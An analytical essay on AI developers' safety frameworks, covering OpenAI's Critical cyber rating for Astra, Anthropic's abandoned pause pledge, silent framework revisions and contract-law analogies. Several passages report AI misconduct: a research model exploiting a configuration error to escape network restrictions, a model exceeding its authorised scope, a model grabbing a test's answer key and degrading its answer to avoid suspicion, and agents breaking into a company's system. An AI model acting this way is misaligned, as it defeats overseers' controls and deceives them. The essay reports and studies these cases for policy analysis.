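Whether OpenAI complied with the second row depends on when the duty began. Read literally, the duty to halt applies to a model that has reached Critical, and OpenAI didn't declare that until 1 September. By then it believed it had adequate safeguards, so the duty never required a complete stop. But if this reading is right, a developer could keep testing until its safeguards were ready and only then declare the threshold met. OpenAI published its doubts in August, but the wording would allow another company to keep such doubts private.

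If "cannot rule out" has the same force at Critical as it had at High in 2025, OpenAI would have had to stop developing Astra on 7 August until it had specified a Critical standard, but it continued part of the work. OpenAI could reply that the controls it introduced that week were the standard, and the framework doesn't require it to publish the standard or have an outsider approve it. The instruction to halt, read literally, ends once OpenAI specifies the safeguards, though other passages require them to be adequate during development.

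The second reading fits the purpose of the rule better, because a model under development can attack systems, and thieves can steal its weights, before it has an official rating. Under that reading, OpenAI's response fell short of a full halt unless its new controls counted as the missing standard. OpenAI did delay parts of Astra's development and release, and said the security work had caused significant expense and delays to its research.

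### Releasing a model rated Critical

OpenAI released Astra despite its Critical rating. It concluded that it had to guard against people misusing the model and against the model taking harmful actions on its own. To reduce misuse, it trained Astra to refuse more reliably. When tested with attempts to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also used classifiers and account monitoring.

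The remaining 8.5 percent may be tolerable if those other layers catch most of it. But OpenAI is supposed to set an effectiveness threshold for each safeguard under the framework, and its announcement gave the score without the threshold, promising more detail at launch. The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had raised this problem with the second version, objecting that even its High standard left the necessary level of assurance very unclear. Without a threshold, outsiders can't tell whether the improvement in Astra's safeguards was enough.

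To test for the second problem, OpenAI gave models very hard or impossible tasks and checked whether they tried to break into the surrounding systems instead. With cyber safeguards off, GPT-5.6 Sol tried in 56 percent of tests and Astra in none. Astra's result is encouraging, but it comes from OpenAI's own tests, and the model might behave differently in a setting the testers hadn't thought of. OpenAI also added monitoring that could stop a task if the model appeared to act without authorisation.

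On 3 September OpenAI began releasing the model, as GPT-6 Astra, to a limited set of organisations, with a wider release to follow. At first, only a small group of testers could use it for advanced cyber security work; more defenders would get access later. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) noted that the safeguards might also interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security. ChatGPT users might have to review an action before the model could continue, while a task started through OpenAI's API would stop.

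OpenAI made a similar choice in November with GPT-6 Cyber, a more specialised model. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reported that the company released it to a small group of vetted customers and planned to extend access to everyone it had approved for advanced security work. OpenAI said the model had helped develop working exploits for 948 flaws in Linux, 588 of them previously unknown. The company had to weigh the danger of such exploits against the value of finding the flaws before attackers did. For cyber security, a Critical rating has so far meant tighter control over who can use a model and how, with no lasting ban on building or selling it.

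### The promised rewrite of OpenAI's framework

OpenAI promised on 18 August to revise the Preparedness Framework to cover safeguards throughout training and deployment and to better reflect future models. Constantin reported that OpenAI said the framework no longer fitted the systems the company was building. *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI's announcement of the April 2025 version, had already called the framework a living document.

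OpenAI does not appear to have published the rewritten framework by early December 2026, so its requirements are unknown. The April 2025 version is still the latest public text to compare OpenAI's conduct against.

OpenAI's later statements suggest a different kind of trigger. In late September, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning. Ideally this would be a safety case, an organised argument from evidence that the risk is acceptable, like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI described full safety cases as a goal and said it was still developing a framework to codify the practice. In November, its *Managing frontier AI risk* set out the company's safeguards in order, from research through internal use to public release.

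Requiring a safety case for every frontier run would move the burden of proof further than "cannot rule out" does. With a capability threshold, tests must first suggest that the model may be dangerous. With this rule, a developer would have to justify continuing even if no test had produced an alarming result. That would help with abilities nobody had thought to test for. It would also make more depend on whoever decides whether the safety case is good enough, which for now is the developer.

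### Delays that no published threshold required

Some of the longest delays of 2026 had little to do with a published capability level. On 20 September, an OpenAI research model in training used a configuration error to get around its network restrictions and gain limited internet access. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on OpenAI's November statement, says the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. OpenAI has since built a control system that can stop a research workload from producing more output within 35 seconds of an instruction. According to the Wall Street Journal, OpenAI also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably kept to its authorised scope in internal tests.

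In both cases the concern was what a model had done or was inclined to do, which capability thresholds capture poorly. Two models equally skilled at breaking into computers would get the same rating even if only one of them stayed within its restrictions.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on 30 November that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Anthropic did this because it had decided that the next generation required better security and better alignment (getting a model to behave as its developers intend) than it had at the time, not because of a threshold or an incident. Global News' *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says* reported that the delay had let Anthropic move staff to security and monitoring, and find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.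 Anthropic had also postponed full internal use of a frontier model and recently paused general releases of new ones.

The delay resembles a trigger without a condition. Anthropic has a duty to wait and a purpose for waiting, but it hasn't published what level of alignment or security would end the delay. It will decide in January whether it is satisfied and will wait longer if it isn't. Its published policy did not require the delay either, because in February Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause.

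The other measure Amodei announced has a clearer condition. After training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it in research to improve the capabilities of later models. The wait is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable successors, which then do the same. Business Standard described it as an experiment. The wait applies even if nobody has found the model dangerous, and it ends after 14 days whether or not safeguards are ready.

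Amodei recommends a wait of 60 to 90 days. To compare this with a 14-day wait, suppose that a new frontier model appears every 90 days and that work on its successor can't begin without it. A 14-day wait would lengthen the cycle to 104 days and slow progress by about 13 percent. A 60-day wait would slow it by 40 percent, and a 90-day wait would halve it. The real effects would probably be smaller, because researchers could keep working with the previous model during the wait. The 14-day wait gives staff some time to study a new model before it starts work on the next one, but seems unlikely to slow progress much.

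In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build the technology first. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. This is another promise without a published test, and it depends entirely on what the company's leaders believe.

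Outsiders have trouble judging even a delay with set dates. In the comments on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), a reader called Archimedes asked whether Anthropic might have finished pretraining one group of models and moved its computers to later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. Another commenter replied that Anthropic had made other sacrifices, such as moving researchers from capabilities to safety, and a third expected an employee to expose a fake pause. Records of how Anthropic used its computers, and of its earlier training schedule, could help answer Archimedes's question. Anthropic has agreed to independent assessment by METR and has begun working with embedded evaluators, who are outsiders with access similar to an employee's, so people outside the company may be able to see those records. But they would have no published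 standard for judging the decision to resume in January.

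## How developers revise the thresholds they wrote

A published standard for ending the delay would bind Anthropic more firmly, but a company that writes its own standard can rewrite it. Anthropic did so in February 2026, when it withdrew its pledge to pause. Its models had not yet reached the levels at which keeping the pledge would have hurt the company most.

### The pledge before February 2026

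Anthropic's first policy matched more capable models with stricter sets of safeguards, called AI Safety Levels. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* summarises the policy as a commitment to pause development and deployment if the company couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Anthropic's original statement that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company's scaling outran its safety procedures.

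Version 2 kept this commitment but included an exception, which Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), a post on his blog Don't Worry About the Vase. Anthropic might lower its own requirements if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards and so posed a serious risk to the world. It would then acknowledge the overall risk from AI, including from its own models, and put significant effort into persuading the US government to regulate.

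Anthropic could also amend the policy regardless of what rivals were doing, whereas the exception required a dangerous rival and a public admission of risk.

### What version 3.0 changed

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, separates what Anthropic plans to do at each capability threshold from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For models that could help expert-backed teams make novel biological weapons, Anthropic plans to extend its existing protections to more uses and to advise policymakers on detecting such threats early. Its recommendation for the industry, which is much more demanding, is that developers make a strong argument that such teams would not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Doing so would probably require security good enough to stop well-resourced attackers from stealing the model.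 Anthropic says it can't commit to following the industry recommendations on its own.

The new version also requires Anthropic to produce a Frontier Safety Roadmap and Risk Reports. The Roadmap sets public goals, which Anthropic grades itself on but does not treat as hard commitments. In each Risk Report, due every three to six months, the company assesses the danger from its models and explains why it thinks the benefits justify the risks. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the assessment is adequate. If a decision to proceed relies heavily on the argument that rivals' models are dangerous anyway, the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve the report.

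In a second post, Mowshowitz objects that nothing in this process has to happen before a release. Anthropic only has to produce an argument that it finds convincing, and he thinks a company can always do that if the release matters enough to it. Anthropic clarified in version 3.1 that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit, but this clarification does not oblige it to pause.

Anthropic's announcement of version 3.0 (2026) gives three reasons for the change:

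- The thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but these results didn't show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial left the question open, and more powerful models were available by the time it ended.
- Governments had acted slowly. Anthropic had hoped that reaching a threshold would help persuade them and other companies to act, but policy had shifted towards competitiveness and growth.
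- One company might be unable to provide the safeguards needed at higher levels. Anthropic cites a report by the research organisation RAND, which describes security against the most capable state attackers as "currently not possible" and likely to need help from national security agencies.

Anthropic said it could have made compliance easy by defining the higher levels loosely, but that this would have undermined the policy's intent. It also argued that pausing alone could let the least careful developers set the pace, but conceded that this situation had not yet arisen.

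### Karnofsky's defence

Karnofsky joined Anthropic full time in January 2025 and led the work on the new version. His *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), a personal defence of the change, argues that a voluntary pause was never a main purpose of these policies. He wanted them to spur work on safeguards, prepare for regulation and build agreement about the risks. He points out that METR's original description of the idea already included the escape clause.

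Karnofsky's case against the old version of Anthropic's policy rests mainly on what he saw inside the company. The safeguards Anthropic adopted in May 2025 were ambitious but feasible, and he believes its models resist attempts to extract weapons advice better than they would have without the policy. But people generally understood the next levels to require protection against state-backed thieves, and Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching the capabilities that would trigger those levels within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to provide that protection in time without pausing, possibly for years, or restricting the company's models so severely that the effect would be similar.

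The rule therefore gave Anthropic a reason to avoid finding that a model had crossed the threshold. Karnofsky reports "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked the relevant capabilities or that safeguards were on track. He doesn't think the company made unreasonable decisions, but he expected the pressure to grow. He argues that a Risk Report should be easier to write honestly because bad news in it carries no automatic penalty.

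This is a good reason to doubt self-administered thresholds, but it doesn't settle what should replace them. If a heavy penalty tempts a company to misread its own test results, the remedy could be to reduce the penalty or to have someone else interpret the results. Version 3.0 does more to reduce the penalty, although it requires outside review when a Risk Report covers a highly capable model and Anthropic has removed important information from the public copy. Mowshowitz cites a related objection by a commenter called aysja, who argues that self-governance is failing if a company can't trust itself to measure the capabilities that would make it pause.

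Karnofsky also argues that achievable goals motivate people better than impossible ones, as a runner may do better aiming for a personal best than for a world record. Some early evidence comes from Anthropic, which had promised to build, by January 2027, an internal system that would match or exceed its outside testers at finding ways around its weapons safeguards. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that it finished in October, nearly three months early. Anthropic was only moderately confident of success when it set the goal, so the target wasn't trivial. But Anthropic chose the goal and judged the result itself, and finishing early doesn't show whether a harder goal would have produced more.

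Karnofsky thought it better to revise the policy on principle than to wait until a threshold was about to apply. He thought waiting would teach other companies that they could scrap such commitments as soon as those became inconvenient. He considered keeping the old version until Anthropic had to invoke its escape clause, but rejected this partly because staff would have had two incompatible plans, and partly because he doubted that invoking the clause would alarm anyone.

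### Whether the pledge was a promise

Whether Anthropic broke its word depends on whether the pledge was a forecast, a statement of intent or a promise, because each creates a different responsibility.

If a company forecasts that it will pause and then doesn't, the forecast was wrong, but the company has done nothing wrong as long as it had good grounds for the forecast. A company that states an intention to pause must be sincere, and it may owe a warning to people it knows are depending on the plan, but it can change its mind. A company that promises to pause gives someone else a claim on what it does, and only the person who received the promise can release the company from it.

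Anthropic's old policy had features of both a promise and a statement of intent, because it set out requirements and commitments but reserved the company's right to revise them. In the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one commenter argues that a developer hasn't committed to pausing under a condition if it can change that condition at any time. On this view, Anthropic should have described the policy as an internal document published for transparency. Another commenter, who had defended the old version, replies that it did make clear when Anthropic would pause, and that whether Anthropic could revise those conditions was a separate matter.

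On a plausible middle reading, Anthropic promised to follow the policy while it was in force and to change it openly before departing from it. This is a weak promise, but a company that secretly ignored its own threshold would break it. By this standard, Anthropic kept its word about pausing when it announced the change in February. Mowshowitz also credits Anthropic for announcing the change in advance, which he considers more honest than silently breaking the commitment later.

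He charges that people had relied on more than this. Reliance doesn't turn every statement into a promise. A farmer who plants according to a weather forecast has no claim against the forecaster if it rains. But reliance matters when the speaker invited it, or knew about it and let it continue. It is then evidence of what the speaker led people to expect, and those who relied on the statement are worse off when the speaker changes course.

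A LessWrong commenter says that Anthropic employees told him on more than a dozen occasions that the policy bound the company, and almost every time said he should hold the company to account. Another says that people made career decisions because of the pledge. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. He suspects the claims that people relied on the pledge are partly true, but is surprised by how few specifics he has seen about who promised what and who made plans because of it.

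Someone who took a job at Anthropic after a senior employee gave an explicit assurance would have a strong complaint. The complaint would be weaker for someone who only read the policy, because the policy disclosed that Anthropic might revise it. The public evidence of such assurances consists mostly of people's recollections. If those recollections are accurate, Mowshowitz is right that Anthropic broke more than a statement of intent, though the promise came as much from what its staff said as from what it published.

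Even then, Anthropic wouldn't necessarily have to keep to the old terms. Mowshowitz says that essentially nobody wants it to pause purely because it once said it would. He quotes Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, as saying that the old policy was unworkable and Anthropic was right to abandon it, but insisting that people should hold the company accountable for breaking its promise. In practice, accountability has mostly meant a loss of trust, which may matter a great deal if Anthropic later asks a rival or a government to rely on a new commitment.

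### Clauses that depend on rivals

Anthropic's old exception and its new policy both make its duties depend on other companies. Under version 2, the duty applied unless Anthropic found that a rival was behaving dangerously, whereas under version 3.0 the duty to delay applies only if Anthropic finds that one of two favourable situations exists. The version 3.0 commitments to delay cover only "highly capable" models, meaning those that could dramatically speed up research in fields such as AI. The table below compares the two versions for a model that has reached a relevant threshold.

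| Situation | Version 2 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model | Have the required safeguards or pause | Delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, has contained the risk | Have the required safeguards or pause | Delay as needed until it matches or exceeds their protection |
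| A competitor at or near the threshold lacks equivalent safeguards and poses a serious risk to the world | May lower its safeguards, but must acknowledge the risk and press for regulation | No duty to delay, but must explain in a Risk Report any reliance on comparisons with competitors |
| Anthropic can't tell what its competitors are doing | Have the required safeguards or pause | No duty to delay |

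The last row may matter most, because Anthropic expects that it will often be unable to tell which situation applies, since developers keep much about their models and safeguards secret. This uncertainty used to leave the duty in place, but now it usually removes it. The change shifts the burden of proof again, in the opposite direction from the "cannot rule out" rule that Anthropic applied to capabilities in 2025.

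Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic could now reach a threshold first and continue, even if this added a substantial risk. For example, neither commitment to delay would apply if Anthropic were only slightly ahead of a careless rival. The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up* reported the new rule more narrowly, writing that Anthropic would not stop developing a dangerous model if a competitor had already released a comparable or better one. The rule does not require such a release.

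Other developers have similar clauses. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), a study of how developers revise their frameworks, notes that the second version of OpenAI's framework lets the company adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework, unlike version 2.0, lets the company consider how much risk it adds relative to competitors when it decides on deployment.

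The argument for such clauses is that once a dangerous model is available without protection, a second one adds little risk. Whether this is true depends on the threat. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an unprotected model gives attackers a 10 percent chance of causing a disaster and a protected one gives them a 1 percent chance. If a rival has released an unprotected model and all attackers simply use the easiest one, the risk is 10 percent whether or not Anthropic protects its own. But if different attackers use different models and succeed independently, the chance of at least one disaster is

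1 − (1 − 0.10) × (1 − 0.01) = 10.9 percent

with Anthropic's safeguards, and

1 − (1 − 0.10) × (1 − 0.10) = 19 percent

without them. The safeguards then prevent almost as much harm as they would if the rival's model didn't exist.

The argument is even weaker for harm that a model might cause on its own. A rival's badly controlled model doesn't make it safer for Anthropic to run one inside its own systems. A clause would therefore be easier to defend if it were limited to misuse and required evidence that attackers could easily switch to the rival's model.

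These clauses can also combine to lower standards across the industry. If one developer relaxes its safeguards, a second may cite the first to justify doing the same, and a third may cite both. Each could claim to have added little risk compared with its competitors, even as the total risk rose.

### The threshold for AI that speeds up AI research

Anthropic has revised one threshold repeatedly as its models approached it. Anthropic's version history (2026) and the changelog of version 3.0 together record the following steps:

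- In October 2024, Anthropic added a threshold for models that could significantly advance AI development. It worried that progress might outpace its ability to assess new risks.
- In March 2025, it split this into two levels. A model would reach the lower one if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher, and the upper one if it could dramatically accelerate the growth of AI systems.
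- In February 2026, it judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the lower level, but said that this was becoming difficult to rule out and required more subjective assessments than it would like. It published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model anyway.
- Two weeks later, version 3.0 replaced both levels with a single threshold for models that could fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams. As a working test, Anthropic would ask whether a model could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one.
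- In April, version 3.1 specified that this meant doubling the rate at which AI capabilities improve, rather than doubling the productivity of researchers.

Anthropic said that the April clarification did not significantly change the substance of the policy, but the two readings can differ greatly. Suppose, for illustration, that the pace of progress is proportional to the square root of the product of research labour and computing power. If a model doubled researchers' productivity and computing power stayed the same, progress would speed up by a factor of only about 1.4. Productivity would have to quadruple for progress to double. A reader who took the threshold to refer to productivity would have expected the duty to begin much earlier.

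The chosen reading also makes the cause harder to identify. New training methods or more computing power could double the pace even if no model did the research, and the speed-up Epoch AI found in 2024 was already close to a doubling.

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that in November, Anthropic first said in an amended prospectus for its planned share sale that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. On 9 November, in the document published with Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, Anthropic said it did not consider that model to have reached the threshold, but was uncertain. The next day, in a second amendment to the prospectus, the company said it had determined that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and "what we expect from future models" rather than on what it had observed from current ones.

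Zinner points out that these statements are compatible, since one is about a particular model and the other is about where the company expects its research to go. But they also show a change in how Anthropic applies the threshold. In version 3.0, the threshold applied once Anthropic determined that "a model" could double the pace. In November, the company took a cautious approach and treated the threshold as met based on models it had yet to build.

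Karnofsky might take this as support for his argument about incentives. He had described strong pressure to deny that models had reached the old levels. Nine months after Anthropic removed the automatic penalty, it declared a threshold met before any current model had clearly reached it. But there are other possible explanations, since a company about to sell shares has legal reasons to warn investors about risks, and it is easier for a company to declare a threshold met when the declaration requires less of it.

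Version 3.0 attached duties to the threshold. Anthropic planned to pursue ambitious security research, keep and analyse records of all critical development work, assess its models' alignment systematically, improve its safeguard testing, and have at least one outside party review its Risk Reports. It had launched the security projects by April and finished improving its safeguard testing by October, before it declared the threshold met. It had a duty to delay only if one of the two situations involving competitors applied. According to Karnofsky, the old policy would have required Anthropic to pause or slow down unilaterally if it reached the upper AI research level.

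### How much of a revision outsiders can see

Anthropic announced the end of its pledge to pause and explained it at length, but said much less about the smaller changes it made at the same time. Zhu tried to measure this problem across the industry by collecting every public version he could retrieve of twelve developers' frameworks, along with whatever they had published about their revisions.

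He compared twelve pairs of consecutive versions, commitment by commitment. A change counted as material if it altered a commitment's scope, threshold, responsible party, strength, disclosure or consequences. He then asked whether someone who read only the developer's own account of the revision would learn of the change. The account might announce it, mention the general type of commitment without explaining what had changed, or omit it entirely. He calculated the share of silent changes in two ways:

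strict rate = (omitted + partly announced) / all material changes

lenient rate = omitted / all material changes

Developers had published an account for eight of the pairs, which contained 392 material changes. The strict rate was 64 percent and the lenient rate 30 percent. For about a third of these changes, a reader of the account would know roughly where to look but not what had changed.

Of 306 changes to existing commitments across all twelve pairs, 75 percent weakened a commitment, removed it, or moved it to another document or a set of recommendations. On the strict measure, developers made 70 percent of weakenings silently, compared with 52 percent of strengthenings.

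Anthropic made 86 material changes to its Responsible Scaling Policy between versions 2.2 and 3.0, more than between any other pair of versions compared. Of these, 56 weakened, removed or relocated a commitment, 4 strengthened one, and 26 added something new. The announcement omitted 58 of the 86 changes by the strict measure and 27 by the lenient one. For example, it didn't mention that Anthropic had dropped a commitment to maintain a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. Anthropic had published a marked-up copy showing every edit for five of its seven revisions, but not for this one.

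An earlier version of Google DeepMind's threshold for AI research gave a doubling of the 2020 to 2024 pace as an example of substantial acceleration. The next version referred only to acceleration from "historical rates", though the company's announcement said it had sharpened its capability levels. Without the number, outsiders would find it harder to argue that a model had crossed the threshold.

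The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain. Claude models did much of the initial coding and the reliability checks, Zhu made the final decisions, and no other person coded the changes independently. The models often disagreed with him about whether a developer had announced a change fully or only partly, so the strict rate is less reliable than the lenient one. The study also counts a minor change in disclosure the same as the loss of a duty to pause. The finding that most changes weaken commitments seems more reliable, since it held when Zhu left out any one developer and when he excluded changes that went in both directions. He doesn't claim that companies hid the changes on purpose. People who write summaries may simply describe the new features they care about.

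He proposes that developers list every material change and its direction. He found that accounts with more separate items tended to leave fewer changes unmentioned, while the length of an account made little difference. Eight pairs are too few to be sure. A full list wouldn't stop a developer from weakening a threshold, but it would let outsiders object to the specific change.

Revisions would matter less if the original commitments were already weak. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored the twelve developers' policies as they stood in 2025, before version 3.0, against 65 weighted criteria drawn partly from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 percent, with a median of 18 percent. A company that matched the best policy in the group on every criterion would have scored 54 percent, so developers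 could improve considerably by copying one another.

No developer scored above 50 percent on the criterion for halting development, and eight of the twelve scored 25 percent or less. METR had found conditions for halting development in eight of the twelve frameworks, but it checked whether they existed, while this assessment graded them. Most developers used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like a pause, and often did not make clear who would make the final decision. The assessors caution that their scoring involved judgement, and that a company's conduct may be better or worse than its documents suggest. A developer that has promised only to consider a pause can decide against one without revising its framework.

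## Whether a trigger binds a developer that did not write it

Critics have a reason to supply stronger triggers when developers write weak ones for themselves and then loosen them. The forum post *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* goes further, proposing that we should "behave as if we wrote if-then commitments a few years ago" and now do whatever they would have required.

### The retroactive argument

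In numbered steps, the argument runs as follows:

1. An if-then commitment is a sound way to handle the risks of AI. If a model has capability X, its developer halts until mitigations Y are in place.
2. People might have written such commitments in 2020, with triggers such as apparent deception, escape from a toy containment and some ability to act as an agent.
3. AI models have now done all of these things, or nearly done them.
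4. A near miss is enough, because a developer should pause when a system looks potentially dangerous, without waiting for proof.
5. We should behave as if we had made the commitments.
6. Nobody knows which mitigations are appropriate.
7. AI companies should therefore pause until, at a minimum, AI safety researchers agree on the mitigations and the companies have fully implemented them.

Accepting that if-then commitments are a good idea does not settle how one comes into force. Karnofsky's primer for the Carnegie Endowment mentions that a developer can adopt a commitment voluntarily or a regulator might enforce one. The retroactive argument relies on neither, so it needs another way for a commitment to come into force.

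The claim about 2020 is hard to check. METR first proposed if-then commitments to companies in 2023, and anyone who writes the list now already knows what models can do. Suppose, for illustration, that ten alarming behaviours would have seemed worth listing in 2020, and that models have since shown six of them. Someone picking three at random in 2020 would have had a one in six chance of choosing only behaviours that models have now shown, while someone picking today can simply choose three of those six. A list whose items have all been met is therefore weaker evidence of danger if its author wrote it afterwards, because readers can't see what the author left off. An author in 2020 might also have attached a milder duty, such as an outside review.

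Looking back is still useful, because people get used to each new ability, and behaviour that would have alarmed researchers in 2020 may pass for an ordinary defect a few years later. A better way to correct for this would be to collect what researchers said at the time about the warning signs they feared, including those that haven't appeared. If that record supported the post's list, the argument would be much stronger.

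The claim that models have met the triggers is better supported. The first item requires only behaviour that looks deceptive, and the podcast host Robert Wiblin describes a model that obtained the answer key to its test and deliberately made its answer worse to avoid suspicion of cheating. On containment, OpenAI's agents broke into a real company's system, Hugging Face's, in July 2026.

The treatment of near misses is less convincing. According to a footnote to the post, one model technically scored too low to qualify on one item, but came close enough to leave some ambiguity. Developers applied a similar rule in 2025, when they added safeguards because they could not rule out a dangerous capability. But apparent deception and toy escapes are already early warnings, since a model that deceives someone in a laboratory hasn't yet hurt anybody. Counting a near miss of an early warning therefore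 adds a second safety margin.

How much margin is right depends on how much of a burden the precaution is. Light safeguards can be worth adding even when the danger is unlikely, but an industry-wide pause of unknown length would burden companies far more than extra safeguards on one model, whether or not the danger was real. If the pause caused a fifth of the loss it would prevent, the probability of danger would have to be above 20 percent to justify it. Someone who fears extinction may well be right that no pause could cause a fifth of that loss, but this is a claim about the size of the danger, which the list does not establish.

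The post also leaves the mitigations unspecified, whereas Karnofsky's commitments specify the safeguards along with the capability. It would have companies implement "whatever mitigations we would have committed to back then", while conceding that nobody knows which mitigations are appropriate. It is reasonable to want a pause when nobody understands the danger, but nobody can derive one from a commitment that was never written.

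The largest gap in the argument is its use of "we". The "we" who should behave as if they had made commitments could be anyone worried about AI, but the companies are the ones that have to pause. If the companies had written the list, their own promise would bind them. The critic needs some rule by which one party's words can bind another to get from "we would have committed" to "they must stop".

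### Offers, silence and outsiders in contract law

Contract law doesn't supply such a rule. In English law, a contract needs an acceptance, and the person who made the offer must normally hear of it. Lord Justice Bowen explained why in the Court of Appeal's 1892 decision in *Carlill v Carbolic Smoke Ball Company*. Without notice, he said, "the two minds may be apart", and there is no agreement.

Silence does not normally count as acceptance of an offer. In *Felthouse v Bindley* (1862), a man offered to buy his nephew's horse and wrote that if he heard no more, he would consider the horse his. The nephew meant to accept but never replied, and the court found no contract. If silence were enough, anyone could force strangers to either answer a letter or be bound by its terms, and AI companies would have to reply to every list of thresholds a critic posted.

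*Carlill* looks more helpful to the critic, because the court gave legal force to words addressed to the whole world. The company advertised a £100 reward to anyone who caught influenza after using its smoke ball, an inhaled remedy, three times a day for two weeks. It said it had deposited £1,000 with a bank to show its sincerity. Louisa Carlill used the ball as directed, caught influenza and claimed the money. The company argued that nobody can make a contract with all the world, that she had never notified it of her acceptance, and that the advertisement was too vague to be a promise. The judges rejected all three defences. They held that the advertisement was an offer to everyone, which became a contract with any person who met its conditions, and that an advertiser of this kind doesn't expect readers to notify it first.

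Lawyers call this a unilateral contract because only one side makes a promise, and the contract binds only that side. The advertisement obliged nobody to use a smoke ball. If a philanthropist offered $1 billion to any developer that stopped training for a year, a developer that stopped could claim the money, but no developer would have to stop.

The case is more of a threat to a developer that has published its own promises. Bowen remarked that "the extravagance of the promises is no reason in law" for releasing the company from them. He and Lord Justice Lindley also found a workable meaning in an advertisement that set no time limit, so a developer couldn't count on escaping a promise just because it uses words such as "significantly". But the developer would have better defences than the smoke ball company, which asked people to do something and promised money if they did. A developer usually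 asks nothing of the people who read its safety framework, and Anthropic reserved the right to revise its own. An employee who took a job in return for a specific assurance would be closer to Carlill's position.

An agreement among some developers wouldn't bind the rest either. The US Supreme Court applied the same rule in *EEOC v. Waffle House, Inc* (2002). Eric Baker, a grill operator, had agreed to arbitrate any employment dispute. The restaurant chain dismissed him after he had a seizure at work, and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, a federal agency, sued the chain for discrimination. The Court held that Baker's agreement didn't limit what the agency could seek in court on his behalf, because the agency had never agreed to arbitrate and "a contract cannot bind a nonparty".

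The agency's power to sue came from Congress, not from a contract. By the same reasoning, contract law would not bind Meta to a trigger that OpenAI and Anthropic signed, but a regulator with statutory powers could demand more of OpenAI and Anthropic than they had promised each other.

### Declarations and demands between states

States have had to settle the same question with no legislature above them. Under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (United Nations, 1980), a treaty creates neither obligations nor rights for a state that is not a party to it unless that state consents. For obligations, Article 35 also requires that the parties intend to create them and that the outside state expressly accept them in writing.

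The International Law Commission (2006), a United Nations body of legal experts, extended this to declarations that a state makes alone. Under Principle 9 of its Guiding Principles, one state's declaration binds other states only to the extent that they "clearly accepted" it. But the Commission recognises that a state's informal conduct, sometimes including silence, can bind it when others may reasonably rely on that conduct. This exception might cover a company that let a government announce it as a supporter of a threshold and took the credit, but it wouldn't cover a company that had only ignored a forum post.

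In the Nuclear Tests cases of 1974, the International Court of Justice held France to its own declarations, not to the demands of the states suing it. Australia and New Zealand had asked the Court to stop France from testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere over the Pacific. While the cases were pending, the French president and his ministers said in a series of statements that the atmospheric tests would end. The Court held that these statements, read together, bound France, which could not take them back arbitrarily. It did not decide whether the tests had been unlawful.

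These rules apply to states, and no developer could invoke them in court. By analogy, though, the critic's list corresponds to Australia's demand. It might lead a developer to make a declaration, but the developer has accepted nothing until it makes one.

### Whether hypothetical consent is enough

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued that a hypothetical contract "is no contract at all". If he is right, the retroactive argument can't be saved by saying that a company would have agreed. Dworkin was writing in "The Original Position" (1973) about John Rawls's theory that just principles are the ones people would choose without knowing their own place in society. In his example, he would have sold a painting for $100 on Monday, not knowing what it was worth, and on Tuesday he learned that it was valuable. Nobody could fairly make him sell it for $100 on Wednesday just because he would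 have agreed to on Monday.

Dworkin also describes a poker game in which the players discover, in the middle of a hand, that the deck is a card short. One player wants to throw the hand in, but the other, who is winning, refuses. We might naturally say that the winner would have agreed before the game to a rule of throwing in such hands. Dworkin thinks the point of saying this is that the rule is so plainly fair that only someone with a good hand would object, not that an imaginary agreement binds the winner.

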